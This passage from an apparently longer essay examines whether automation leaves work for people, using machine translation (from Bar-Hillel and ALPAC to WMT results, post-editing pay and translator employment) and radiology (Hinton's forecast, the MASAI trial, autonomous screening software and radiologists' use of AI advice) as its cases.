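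Bar-Hillel warned against measuring a translation program's progress by how much ambiguity it removes. Suppose the words of a twenty-word Russian sentence allow 30,000 combinations of English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three renderings for each of the other four cuts the combinations to 3⁴, or 81. That removes more than 99 percent of the possibilities, yet a random choice among the rest would be wrong 80 times out of 81. Bar-Hillel compared this to what others had called the "80% fallacy". He wrote that the last 20 percent of the work takes many times the effort of the first 80, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

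He also warned that as specialist glossaries made translation programs more accurate, the remaining mistakes would become harder to notice. A particular Russian word in a chemistry paper almost always has the same English equivalent, so a program with a chemistry glossary will nearly always translate it correctly. When the word means something else, the translation makes sense but is false, and the post-editor has no reason to question it.

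### ALPAC and the translator's assistant

Official opinion in the United States soon became as skeptical as Bar-Hillel. ALPAC, a committee that the National Academy of Sciences had set up at the request of the director of the National Science Foundation, published *Language and Machines* in 1966. As Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*, the committee found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". By machine translation, it meant translation with no human help, not even editing.

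The alternative was post-editing, but the committee could not "assess the difficulty and cost" of it, according to an account by the translation company Pangeanic. So in 1966 nobody knew how many post-editors the machines would need or what they would earn, although Bar-Hillel had already made post-editors part of the plan. The committee did find that human translation was cheaper than machine translation for a document with more than 20 readers, presumably because each reader lost time on a poor text. Government funding for machine translation dwindled. Kay (1973) complained that no one had acted on any of the committee's positive recommendations.

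Martin Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, proposed a "translator's amanuensis" in *The proper place of men and machines in language translation* (1980). It was a word processor with some simple functions to help a person translate. Kay wrote that full automation had no chance of meeting the fast-growing need for translation, because advances in linguistics had not touched the core of the problem. Yet he also thought that gradual improvements to the assistant could eventually lead to full machine translation, so he was proposing a sensible order in which to automate translators' work rather than a permanent role for them.

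In post-editing, the machine translates and a person corrects the result, which reverses Kay's division of labor. It follows the left-over principle that Bainbridge criticized in process plants. For a couple of decades after 1980, the industry mostly followed Kay. Translators adopted *translation memories*, which store sentences they have already translated and suggest them when a similar sentence comes up. The industry moved toward post-editing once machine drafts became good enough to be worth correcting.

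### How machines learned about playpens

Bar-Hillel's paper was an appendix to a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), which has a section criticizing his colleagues' faith in statistics. Around 1990 researchers at IBM showed what statistics could do. They took millions of sentences from the Canadian Parliament's proceedings, which exist in English and French, and had a computer count which words tended to correspond. To translate a source sentence *s*, the program looks for the target sentence *t* with the highest value of

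P(t) × P(s | t)

P(t) is the probability that *t* occurs in the target language, so it favors natural sentences. P(s | t) is the probability that someone who meant *t* would have written *s*, so it favors accurate translations. Neither probability requires a hand-written dictionary or grammar rules.

Such a program could translate "pen" correctly without any information about size. The French for a playpen is *parc*, which also means a park, so "dans le parc" is a common phrase. But the program processed only a few words at a time, which mostly excluded the mentions of John and his toys, and Bar-Hillel's objection to relying on neighboring words still applied.

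Neural systems, which replaced the statistical ones from about 2016, got further. A neural network turns each word into a long list of numbers and adjusts the numbers for *pen* according to the other words in the passage, including *toy*, *box* and *John*. During training it predicts each word of a human translation and changes its internal settings slightly whenever it is wrong. Over billions of sentences, it predicts better if its settings reflect which things fit into which, because people use that knowledge when they write. Large language models are trained the same way on far more text, most of which is not translation.

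Bar-Hillel was right in 1960 that choosing the playpen sense of "pen" takes knowledge of the world, and that John's story does not contain it. But he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write the knowledge down. A learning program picks it up from sentences people have written, which is also how such programs get around Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) agrees with Bar-Hillel that supplying the knowledge by hand was impractical, and proposes learning from large amounts of ordinary text instead.

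Bar-Hillel's conclusion has another weakness that does not depend on technology. His standard was the average human translator, who he knew makes mistakes. A machine therefore needs a post-editor to reach that standard only if its mistakes are more frequent or more serious than a person's.

### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached human parity. Bilingual judges scored translated sentences without knowing where they came from, and the system's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translators.

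Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk replied the same year in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They had professional translators compare the system's output with human translations. The translators clearly preferred the human version for accuracy when they judged whole articles, but not when they judged single sentences. A system that translated each sentence separately could call the same thing by two names in one article, an error that isn't visible in a single sentence. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that part of the Chinese test material had itself been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate. The machine's advantage disappeared on text originally written in Chinese.

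The critics were right about the 2018 system, but they objected to how people had tested it, so their objections could not show that later systems would fail a better test.

### Results since 2025

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now uses texts originally written in the source language and evaluates them as whole documents. For the 2025 contest, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues also picked the hardest news, speech and social media texts they could find (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). Professional translators marked the errors and, for most language pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100. The table shows some of the results.

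| From English into | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, equaled or beat them in 10. Professionals wrote the human translations, but without the editing that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. The results are therefore strong evidence that machines have caught up with ordinary professional work in several large languages, but weaker evidence about the best human work.

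Closer evaluation gives more mixed results. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional linguists re-evaluate English–Russian translations from 2024. The official judges had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage. The linguists spent more than six minutes and found seven times as many errors. By total weight of errors, the human translation came third, behind two systems. By the linguists' overall scores for accuracy and fluency, it came first, by 83.94 to 83.87. Popov and colleagues think that the best systems may have passed people in accuracy but still write less fluently. Most readers will not spend six minutes on a passage, so they may not notice the difference.

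Bar-Hillel thought literature was the kind of text furthest beyond machines. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he wanted a novel's translator to know the author's life and background, to have imagination, and preferably to have lived among speakers of the language. Literary passages got the highest scores of all in the 2025 contest, but the contest hardly tested what he had in mind. The English passages came from a single amateur story that the organizers had not selected for difficulty, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that judges who count errors may reward a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

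Machine translation fails more clearly in small languages. The best system scored 9.8 out of 100 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, but the human translation scored 9.6 and the judges agreed very little, so something was also wrong with the test. Better evidence comes from *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), which describes a translation model that the Canadian company Cohere trained partly on scores from another model. Training on these scores made the translation model worse at several languages with little written material, because the scoring model was weak in them too.

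The lack of text in these languages protects their human translators, but few customers pay for such translations. The telephone operators on Santa Catalina kept their jobs for a similar reason.

### A new sentence about nurses

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects modern counterparts of the pen sentence. More than 300 contributors sent in 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Nearly all of the leading systems tested, up to ten per example, had to fail on each one. One example reads, "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all chose the female one, although only men can hold a men's record. Another example is the Italian for "How do you say *formaggio* in English?" Most systems translated *formaggio* too, so the translated question already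 contained the answer.

Contributors wrote rules for checking each example. The rule for the example about nurses excludes the Czech word *sestra* and similar terms, which imply that the nurses are women. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied the rules in about 42 percent of the hardest examples, and Google Translate in about 2 percent. The contributors' own translations passed almost every time because the organizers rejected any example whose human translation failed. The examples are a stress test, so they don't measure how often systems mistranslate ordinary text. At Cohere, even an early version of the model translated more than 90 percent of its training documents without a major error, as judged by another model. Ambiguous words are still among the most common difficulties that Zouhar and colleagues collected, so Bar-Hillel was right that this kind of exception persists.

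When the researchers then gave the systems the contributors' rules before asking for a translation, the average pass rate rose from 7 percent to 90 percent. When the systems had to write their own rules first, it rose only to 13 percent. The systems could nearly always translate the sentence correctly if they had the rules, but on their own they usually did not notice that it contained a trap. People are better at this, though less than one might expect. Twenty-two fluent speakers rated a sample of the translations without seeing the rules and gave the human versions an average of 81 and Gemini's 77. After reading the rules, they gave them 91 and 68.

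This result matters for post-editing because a post-editor normally has no rules. Someone has to suspect an error in the sentence about the nurses, even though it reads well in Czech.

### What post-editing pays

Agencies usually pay translators by the word, and they pay less per word for post-editing a machine draft than for translating. Whether the translator benefits from the time the draft saves depends on the rate and her speed. In an invented example, a translator earns 12 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, which makes $48. If post-editing pays 7 cents, she must edit about 690 words an hour to earn the same. With a good draft she may manage 1,000 words and make $70. If the agency then sees how fast the work goes and lowers the rate to 4 cents, she makes $40 an hour for the same work.

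Translators paid by the word also earn no more for a hard sentence than for an easy one of the same length. At 7 cents a word, "The box was in the pen" earns 42 cents, like any other six-word sentence, even though the translator has to work out which kind of pen is meant.

Careful checking was slow in the English–Russian study. The linguists spent six minutes on each passage of about 35 words, or roughly 330 words an hour, which is no faster than many people translate. They also had to classify every error, which a post-editor does not. Still, someone paid 7 cents a word could not afford to work near that pace, and would have to read quickly and trust the draft. According to the exceptions argument, the remaining work will be more skilled and better paid. Post-editing can require more skill than translating because the mistakes are hard to spot, but it is paid as if it required less.

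In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union with a translators' association, surveyed its members and got about 800 replies. Of the translators, 36 percent said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower. But many of the society's translators work on books, which most people expected to be the safest part of the profession.

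### Counting translators

Official figures look much better. BLS counted about 50,900 jobs for interpreters and translators in the United States in 2008 and about 78,300 in 2023, including the self-employed. Median pay for those on a payroll rose from about $38,900 to $57,100, a gain of roughly 5 percent after inflation. Machine translation became free and good over the same period, so anyone relying on these figures could reasonably have concluded that it had not harmed translators.

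In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labor markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023, using Google searches to measure how widely people in each area used Google Translate. Where use grew by one percentage point more, the number of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that the country would have gained about 28,000 more translating jobs without machine translation. Based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics count for 2023, that is about a quarter of the jobs that would have existed.

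The estimate has weak points. Areas that adopted Google Translate quickly may have differed in other ways, and a translator in Ohio can work for a client in California, so automation in one area also affects translators elsewhere. Searches are also a better measure of the public's use of machine translation than of agencies' use. But the result is plausible, and it explains how translators could lose work to machines while their number rose. The number of telephone operators also rose while Bell's first cities were switching to dial.

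BLS's counts also combine translators, who write, with interpreters, who speak. Hospitals, schools and courts have needed more interpreters as the population has become more diverse, and that growth can hide a decline in written work. BLS forecast that employment in the combined group would grow 24 percent in the decade from 2020, but only 2 percent in the decade from 2023.

### More translation than ever

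The amount of translation has grown, as people who expect translators to prosper often point out. Google said in 2016 that its service translated more than 100 billion words a day. At 2,500 words a day per person, that would take 40 million translators, many times more than the world has ever had. Almost none of this was work that translators lost, because people were using the service to read menus, messages and web pages that nobody would have paid to have translated.

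Almost none of the text that Google translates has created work for translators. If one word in a thousand of its 100 billion a day had gone to post-editors who each covered 5,000 words a day, the work would have employed 20,000 people. The share was surely far smaller, because someone who wants to read a menu accepts a few mistakes. A bank must do something about a check it cannot process, but a doubtful translation becomes an exception only if somebody will pay to have it reviewed. Higher demand can offset the jobs lost to automation, but only where the new customers want a person involved.

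Machine drafts lower the cost of translating a manual, so a manufacturer may have it translated into twenty languages instead of five and want a person to check all twenty. This probably explains part of the growth in translators' jobs up to 2023. How long the effect lasts depends on whether people keep doing the checking.

### Machines that post-edit

Machines are starting to do post-editing as well. Cohere's researchers had one model draft a translation, another mark the errors and a third correct them, and repeated the last two steps until no major error was left, up to a limit of ten times. They used the results to train North Small Translate, which can also post-edit and estimate the quality of a translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some checking tasks, language models agree with human judges as closely as the judges agree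 with each other.

Automatic scores are not always reliable, however. In the 2025 contest, one system had the best automatic scores in nearly every language pair, but human judges ranked it well below the best systems. The difference may be due to its developers having used similar scores to train it.

The organizers of the WMT contest no longer treat translation from scratch as the standard. In the rules for a 2026 task on scoring translations, WMT (2026) announced that its reference translations would be machine output that either people had post-edited or software had selected and reviewed.

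### Where the law requires a person

Some translation must have a person's name on it. American immigration authorities accept a foreign birth certificate only with an English translation whose translator certifies that it is complete and accurate. Spain and Germany authorize sworn translators for official documents. In the United States, the Court Interpreters Act of 1978 directs federal courts to use certified or otherwise qualified interpreters for defendants in cases the government brings.

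These rules are the best support for the existence claim because they do not depend on machine errors. A defendant whose testimony was mistranslated needs someone to question and hold responsible, and a translator can lose a license or be sued. The number of documents that need a person therefore does not fall as the machines improve.

The rules protect the translator's role in approving translations more than the amount of work available. The immigration rule requires a competent translator to vouch for the result, but does not forbid starting from a machine's draft. Someone who translated five certificates a day can perhaps check and sign thirty, so the fee will tend to fall. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services explicitly accepted this arrangement by allowing hospitals that receive federal money to use machine translation for critical texts, as long as a qualified human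 translator reviewed the result.

Court interpreters are in a stronger position than certifying translators because they must be present for the whole hearing, however long it lasts. Their protection could still disappear if legislators came to trust machines, or if courts that could not find an interpreter for a rare language began using a machine instead of postponing the hearing.

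## Radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. As with court interpreters, the law protects their role. The American government's health insurance programs pay for a scan only if a licensed physician gives it the final reading. In most of the earlier cases, people expected machines to leave more work for humans than they did, but the famous mistake in radiology was to expect them to leave almost none.

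### Hinton's forecast and the replies

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who pioneered neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was "completely obvious" that software that learns from examples would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has already run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

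The economist Joshua Gans was there and found the argument compelling. He remembers no objection from the two other AI researchers on stage, and in the video that The Decoder describes, one of them is nodding. Gans later separated Hinton's prediction, that software would take over the diagnosis of images, from his advice to stop training people. Hinton had the expertise to make the prediction, but the advice depended on many things outside his field. The advice was also risky, because American radiologists train for five or six years. If hospitals had followed it and the software had arrived late, they would have had no new radiologists from about 2022.

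Gans and his co-authors replied in their book *Prediction Machines* by listing five tasks that people would keep "at least in the short and medium term": choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the software's output, training the software on new technology, and overruling it, perhaps because of information it lacked. Only overruling the software is clearly work on exceptions. They left open whether radiologists or some other specialists would do these tasks.

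The Economist was more confident in *AI, radiology and the future of work*. It argued that AI would remain narrow for the foreseeable future, "a sort of electronic idiot-savant", nearly the same phrase Langlois had used about machines in 2002. It also argued that radiologists do much besides analyzing images, and that cheaper scans would mean more scans. Its advice to anyone training as a radiologist, that it was "probably safe to carry on", turned out to be much better than Hinton's.

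### The profession in 2025 and 2026

American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10 percent in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Mousa puts the average at $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. The radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has grown by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

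Growth of 10 percent in a decade is modest, and it reflects how many doctors finished training more than how many hospitals wanted. Pay and vacancies are better evidence of demand. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Hinton was therefore wrong about jobs, and those who said in 2016 that people would still be needed were right. But they may not have been right for the reason the exceptions argument gives. Commentators offer at least five explanations for why the profession is doing well, and only one is about cases the software cannot handle.

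### Cases the software gets wrong

Software that does well on a test often does worse in a new hospital. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from elsewhere, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. Developers often don't check for this. Of the products from 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital.

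Rare and awkward cases cause more trouble. Developers usually train their software on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, so the training data contain few blurred scans or unusual diseases. One program that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it. A radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the metal leaves bright streaks in the image.

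These exceptions support the argument, but they cannot explain much of the demand for radiologists, because most scans never go through an automated process. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology programs, and most look for a single finding in a single type of image. About 60 percent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Even where a program exists, a radiologist normally reads every scan as well, so a better program with fewer exceptions has little effect on a hospital's staffing.

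Curtis Langlotz, who directs a center for AI in medical imaging at Stanford, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection programs can slow radiologists down because someone has to decide which flagged findings are real.

The record of earlier software is a reason to distrust good test results. In 1998 the FDA approved software that helps radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays), and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for using it. By 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms. Researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software had done 20 percent more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The programs of the 2020s are much better, but this history gave hospitals good reason to adopt them slowly.

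### The rest of the job

Radiologists also supervise scans, advise other doctors, talk to patients and teach. Researchers followed radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one task, doctors spend more time on the others.

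This explains why software that reads scans could not eliminate the profession, but it does not show that the profession would stay the same size. If a hospital has 100 radiologists and software halves the time they spend reading, it needs 82 for the same number of scans. If software does all the reading, it needs 64. The remaining 36 would keep their jobs only if the hospital had more non-reading work and was willing to pay for it.

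The 36 percent may also be out of date. A reader who replied to Mousa pointed out that many radiologists now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, read 150 to 200 studies on each night shift for a decade. For radiologists like these, Hinton was not far wrong to treat reading scans as the whole job.

### More scans

The strongest explanation for the rise in demand is that doctors order more scans. Caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. Americans have grown older, and more of them have insurance. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that software has made imaging faster and cheaper.

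When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' output rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year, and nobody lost their job. After hospitals in the United States made the same change, the median wait for an X-ray report for patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more imaging, which rose 60 percent per 1,000 insured Americans between 2000 and 2008.

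If caseloads keep growing about 3.2 percent a year, as they did from 2018 to 2025, and the rest of the job grows with them, the hospital that needed only 82 radiologists would need 100 again after about six years. The hospital whose software did all the reading would need 100 again after about 14 years. Growth in volume can therefore offset the job losses from a large amount of automation if the automation comes slowly, as it did for telephone operators in the 1920s, but not if it comes within two or three years.

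The extra scans create work because a doctor must review every scan in an American hospital, even one that looks normal, while most text that people put through free translation software needs no expert review.

### Signatures and insurance

The requirement that a physician read each scan comes partly from Medicare and Medicaid, the government insurance programs that mainly cover older and poorer Americans. It also comes from the FDA, which treats assistive and autonomous imaging software differently. With assistive software, a physician must read the scan and sign the report, and the maker only has to show that the software matches products already on sale. Autonomous software needs no physician, but its maker must also show that it will reject any scan it cannot reliably read.

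In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous program, to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its designers wrote the exceptions into the product. The patient must be an adult without an earlier diagnosis of the disease, the images must meet a minimum resolution, and the program must stop and refer the patient to a specialist if glare or poor focus spoils the photographs.

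Liability is another obstacle to autonomous software. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one software defect could harm many patients. Their contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. One insurer, Berkley, calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital without coverage can't afford to let software sign reports.

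Like the rules for certified translations, payment and insurance rules protect a human role however good the software gets. Of the reasons radiologists still read scans, these rules are also the most likely to change suddenly. Medicare started paying for computer aids and then stopped, and it could decide to pay for readings without a physician. Insurers could begin to cover such readings once they have enough claims data to set a price. The maker of IDx-DR already gets around the lack of coverage by promising to compensate clinics for the program's errors if they have followed the FDA's conditions.

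### MASAI: one reader instead of two

Breast screening in Europe is the best place to see how radiologists' work changes when the rules allow software to do more. Two radiologists usually read every mammogram there, although about 97 percent are normal.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas for them.

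According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader. For every 100 women, that means 90 single readings and 20 readings for the ten mammograms read by two people. The total is 110 readings, compared with 200 if two people read every mammogram. The measured reduction in reading work was 44 percent. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with no significant increase in false alarms.

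Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have harmed the patient. A better test is how many cancers turn up after a clear mammogram and before the next one. These are called interval cancers, and they are often aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the trial's final results:

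| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The press release reprinted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduced interval cancers by 12 percent, but the trial does not establish that. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a moderate increase. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20 percent worse, and they narrowly succeeded, since 1.18 is below 1.20. The improvement in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant.

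The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. But results from elsewhere are similar. After Denmark's national program introduced AI, the reading workload fell by 33.5 percent and cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings.

Gommers said that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Radiologists are still needed, but there would be much less work for them. A program that employed 100 people full time to read mammograms would need about 56, even though the software never reads a mammogram alone. Sweden and its neighbors are short of radiologists, so for now the time saved is welcome and nobody needs to lose a job.

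### Radiologists who did not use the answer

The Swedish radiologists worked well with the software, but MASAI could not show how much of the benefit came from sorting the mammograms and how much from marking suspicious areas. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested directly whether radiologists make good use of a program's opinion.

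The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote readings and had them assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI gave a probability for each possible disease. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgments of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

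The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. It also rose for radiologists who were uncertain and fell for those who were confident. Seeing the clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

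Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own judgment, although both came from the same X-ray. If 10 percent of patients have a disease, the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist then sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have the disease, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31 percent. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and gives it the same weight. A radiologist who counts the prediction as new evidence multiplies by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64 percent, when the probability is still 31 percent. If radiologists only gave the AI too little weight, its advice would still help them a little, but counting the same evidence twice can make them worse than they were alone.

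Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's advice. They found that with better training, many more cases would be suitable for the two together. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a similar proposal by the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar. Rajpurkar is one of Agarwal's co-authors, so the proposal is not independent support.

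Other evidence suggests that doctors trust software too much. In a 2004 study that Mousa describes, breast specialists with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while another group without prompts found 68 percent. The gap was widest for cancers that the software had missed, apparently because the specialists took the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. Whether radiologists trust the software too little or too much probably depends on the program and the setting, but in both studies the doctors did a poor job of checking it.

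The clinical history is the experiment's best evidence for a lasting human contribution, because it gave radiologists useful information that the AI didn't have. That information was missing because privacy rules and practical obstacles make such records hard to collect for training, and those obstacles may well shrink.

### Software that clears normal scans

If radiologists and software work better apart than together, it makes sense for software to report the clearly normal scans by itself and pass the rest to people, as the exceptions argument describes. The software gives each scan a risk score, and whoever runs the program sets the threshold below which no person looks at the scan. Raising the threshold saves more work but misses more cancers. Cabot Bank made the same kind of choice when it set how doubtful an amount had to be before a keyer saw it, though a misread check is easier to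 correct than a missed cancer.

Researchers in Norway tested the idea on 30,724 past breast examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that sorting by AI could have cut human reading by about 70 percent while missing 2.7 percent of the cancers that the radiologists had found at screening. At the detection rate of MASAI's control group, that would be about 14 missed cancers for every 100,000 women screened. AI might also find some cancers that radiologists miss, since double reading in MASAI missed about a quarter of them. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, within the margin the researchers had set for calling it no worse.

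Regulators have gone further in Europe than in the United States:

| Product | What it may do without a radiologist | Authorized |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Diagnose diabetic eye disease | United States, 2018 |
| ChestLink (Oxipit) | Report chest X-rays | European Union, 2022 |
| Vara, independent reading | Act as the second reader of a mammogram | European Union, October 2025 |
| Vara, autonomous triage | Report clearly normal screening mammograms | European Union, September 2026 |

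*Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* describes the European clearance of ChestLink, which came after radiologists had resisted full automation of parts of their job for years. Vara, a Berlin company whose software many German screening centers use, first received permission for the software to replace the second reader. Its newer certificate is the first in breast screening to let software close a case that no radiologist has seen. Mammograms that the software does not close still go to at least one radiologist, and the certificate does not cover women who already have symptoms.

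The evidence for the newer certificate is weaker than Vara's account suggests. The main study behind it followed 463,094 German women, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. But The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that radiologists read those mammograms too, so the study did not test the software working alone. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI, which makes the comparison less reliable than one from a randomized trial.

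Vara monitors every site and returns it to human reading if the cancer detection rate or another measure goes outside set limits. This sensible precaution works only if enough radiologists are available and still in practice. A program that had used the software to cut its staff might have too few radiologists, and those who remained might have lost the skill needed to take over, which fades with disuse, as Bainbridge observed in process plants. Radiologists in training face a related danger. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to see when the machine is wrong.

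Approval does not oblige European screening programs to use these products. National guidelines determine how the programs read mammograms, and Vara does not expect any to switch at once. Some programs have begun to replace the second reader with AI. Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, reports that the Korean company Lunit announced in September 2026 that its software would do the second reading by itself at sites in Stockholm. The United Kingdom's National Health Service has begun recruiting for a trial called EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, says that the trial will test AI in place of the second reader at 30 sites.

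American programs normally use one reader, so replacing that reader would mean that no person looked at the images. Amy Patel, who directs a breast care center in Missouri, doubts that the evidence and the regulations are strong enough to justify that. Single reading and the payment rules probably explain more of the difference between the two continents than software quality does, since the same products are sold on both.

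### Hinton's revision

In May 2025 Hinton told Steve Lohr of *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. Lohr's article, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025), contrasted the 2016 forecast with the growth of the Mayo Clinic's radiology department. *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that Hinton said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images, and radiologists to be more efficient and more accurate.

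The revision is fair to the narrow prediction, since the AI in Agarwal's experiment dates from 2019, three years after the Toronto conference, and beat most of the radiologists on chest X-rays. It is less fair to the advice, which was about training people for a whole profession. The new forecast could also be wrong in the opposite direction. If Agarwal and colleagues are right that radiologists combine their judgment with the AI's badly, hospitals will have a reason to separate the two, and the combination may be a stage on the way to software reading many scans alone. In centaur chess, such a stage lasted about 12 years.

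### How the claims stand

Radiology supports the claim that some people are still needed, and so far it supports the numbers claim better than any of the other cases. Demand for radiologists has risen over ten years in which image software improved enormously. But the conclusion of the exceptions argument has been true here mainly by accident, because few radiologists owe their jobs to exceptions. Their work is mostly reading every scan, whether or not software could have handled it, and doing a doctor's other tasks.

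Pay supports the quality claim, but the work is not obviously better. Chang says that radiologists have to read more studies every year for a lower fee each, and that many burn out. Leaving radiologists the hard cases could also lower their pay. Many American breast radiologists are paid by the number and type of scans they read, and routine screening pays well for the time it takes. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, worries that if AI takes over screening mammograms, radiologists will be left with only complex cases and their pay could change dramatically. Manisha Bahl of Harvard expects the same change to give them more time for patients and for cases that need their expertise. Both could be right, because a fee schedule can pay less for more skilled work, as translation agencies have done with post-editing.

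Radiologists' continued employment is weak evidence of how a bookkeeper or a programmer would fare against equally good software, because payment rules, licensing and malpractice insurance protect radiologists in ways that most occupations lack. Gans draws a broader conclusion. He calls radiologists a canary in the coal mine that is still alive, which he thinks should make everyone more confident that AI will not displace people.

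### Signs of a shrinking job

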